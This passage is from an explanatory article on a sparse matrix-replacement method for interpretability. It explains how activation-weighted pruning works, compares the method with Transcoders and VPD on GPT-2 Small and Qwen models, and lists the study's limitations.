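over a sample of the activations h that reach the matrix. The data therefore help to decide which entries should be zero. Suppose an output equals 0.1p + q, where p and q are uncorrelated inputs with mean squares of 100 and 0.01, and there is room for only one weight. Judged by size alone, the weight of 0.1 should go. But dropping it adds 1 to the mean squared error, whereas dropping the weight of 1 adds only 0.01. The method therefore keeps the smaller weight.

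Finding the best pair of matrices is computationally hard, as best-subset selection is, so the program approximates it by alternately improving A with B fixed and B with A fixed. Another version uses no activations, but it can waste nonzero entries on inputs that the model rarely receives.

Yan and colleagues compared the method with Transcoders and VPD by replacing one matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The method predicted text as well as the others while using less than 1% as much data to build the replacement. When the replacements were equally accurate, its circuits also generally needed fewer connections. Counting connections favors a method designed to have few of them, since a Transcoder limits the number of active units but leaves each one densely connected. But the method's circuits also had fewer units, so its advantage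 doesn't come only from counting connections.

The original version of VPD never became accurate enough for the circuit comparison, so the researchers used a version with a different training objective. Their results don't show how the original would perform with better training. They also measured each circuit against its own replacement model, so a good circuit may still reproduce that model's errors. In the larger models, they replaced only one matrix, so we don't know whether errors would accumulate if they replaced them all. And they judged what the units mean only by inspecting a selection of them, which is much weaker evidence than the counts of units and connections.
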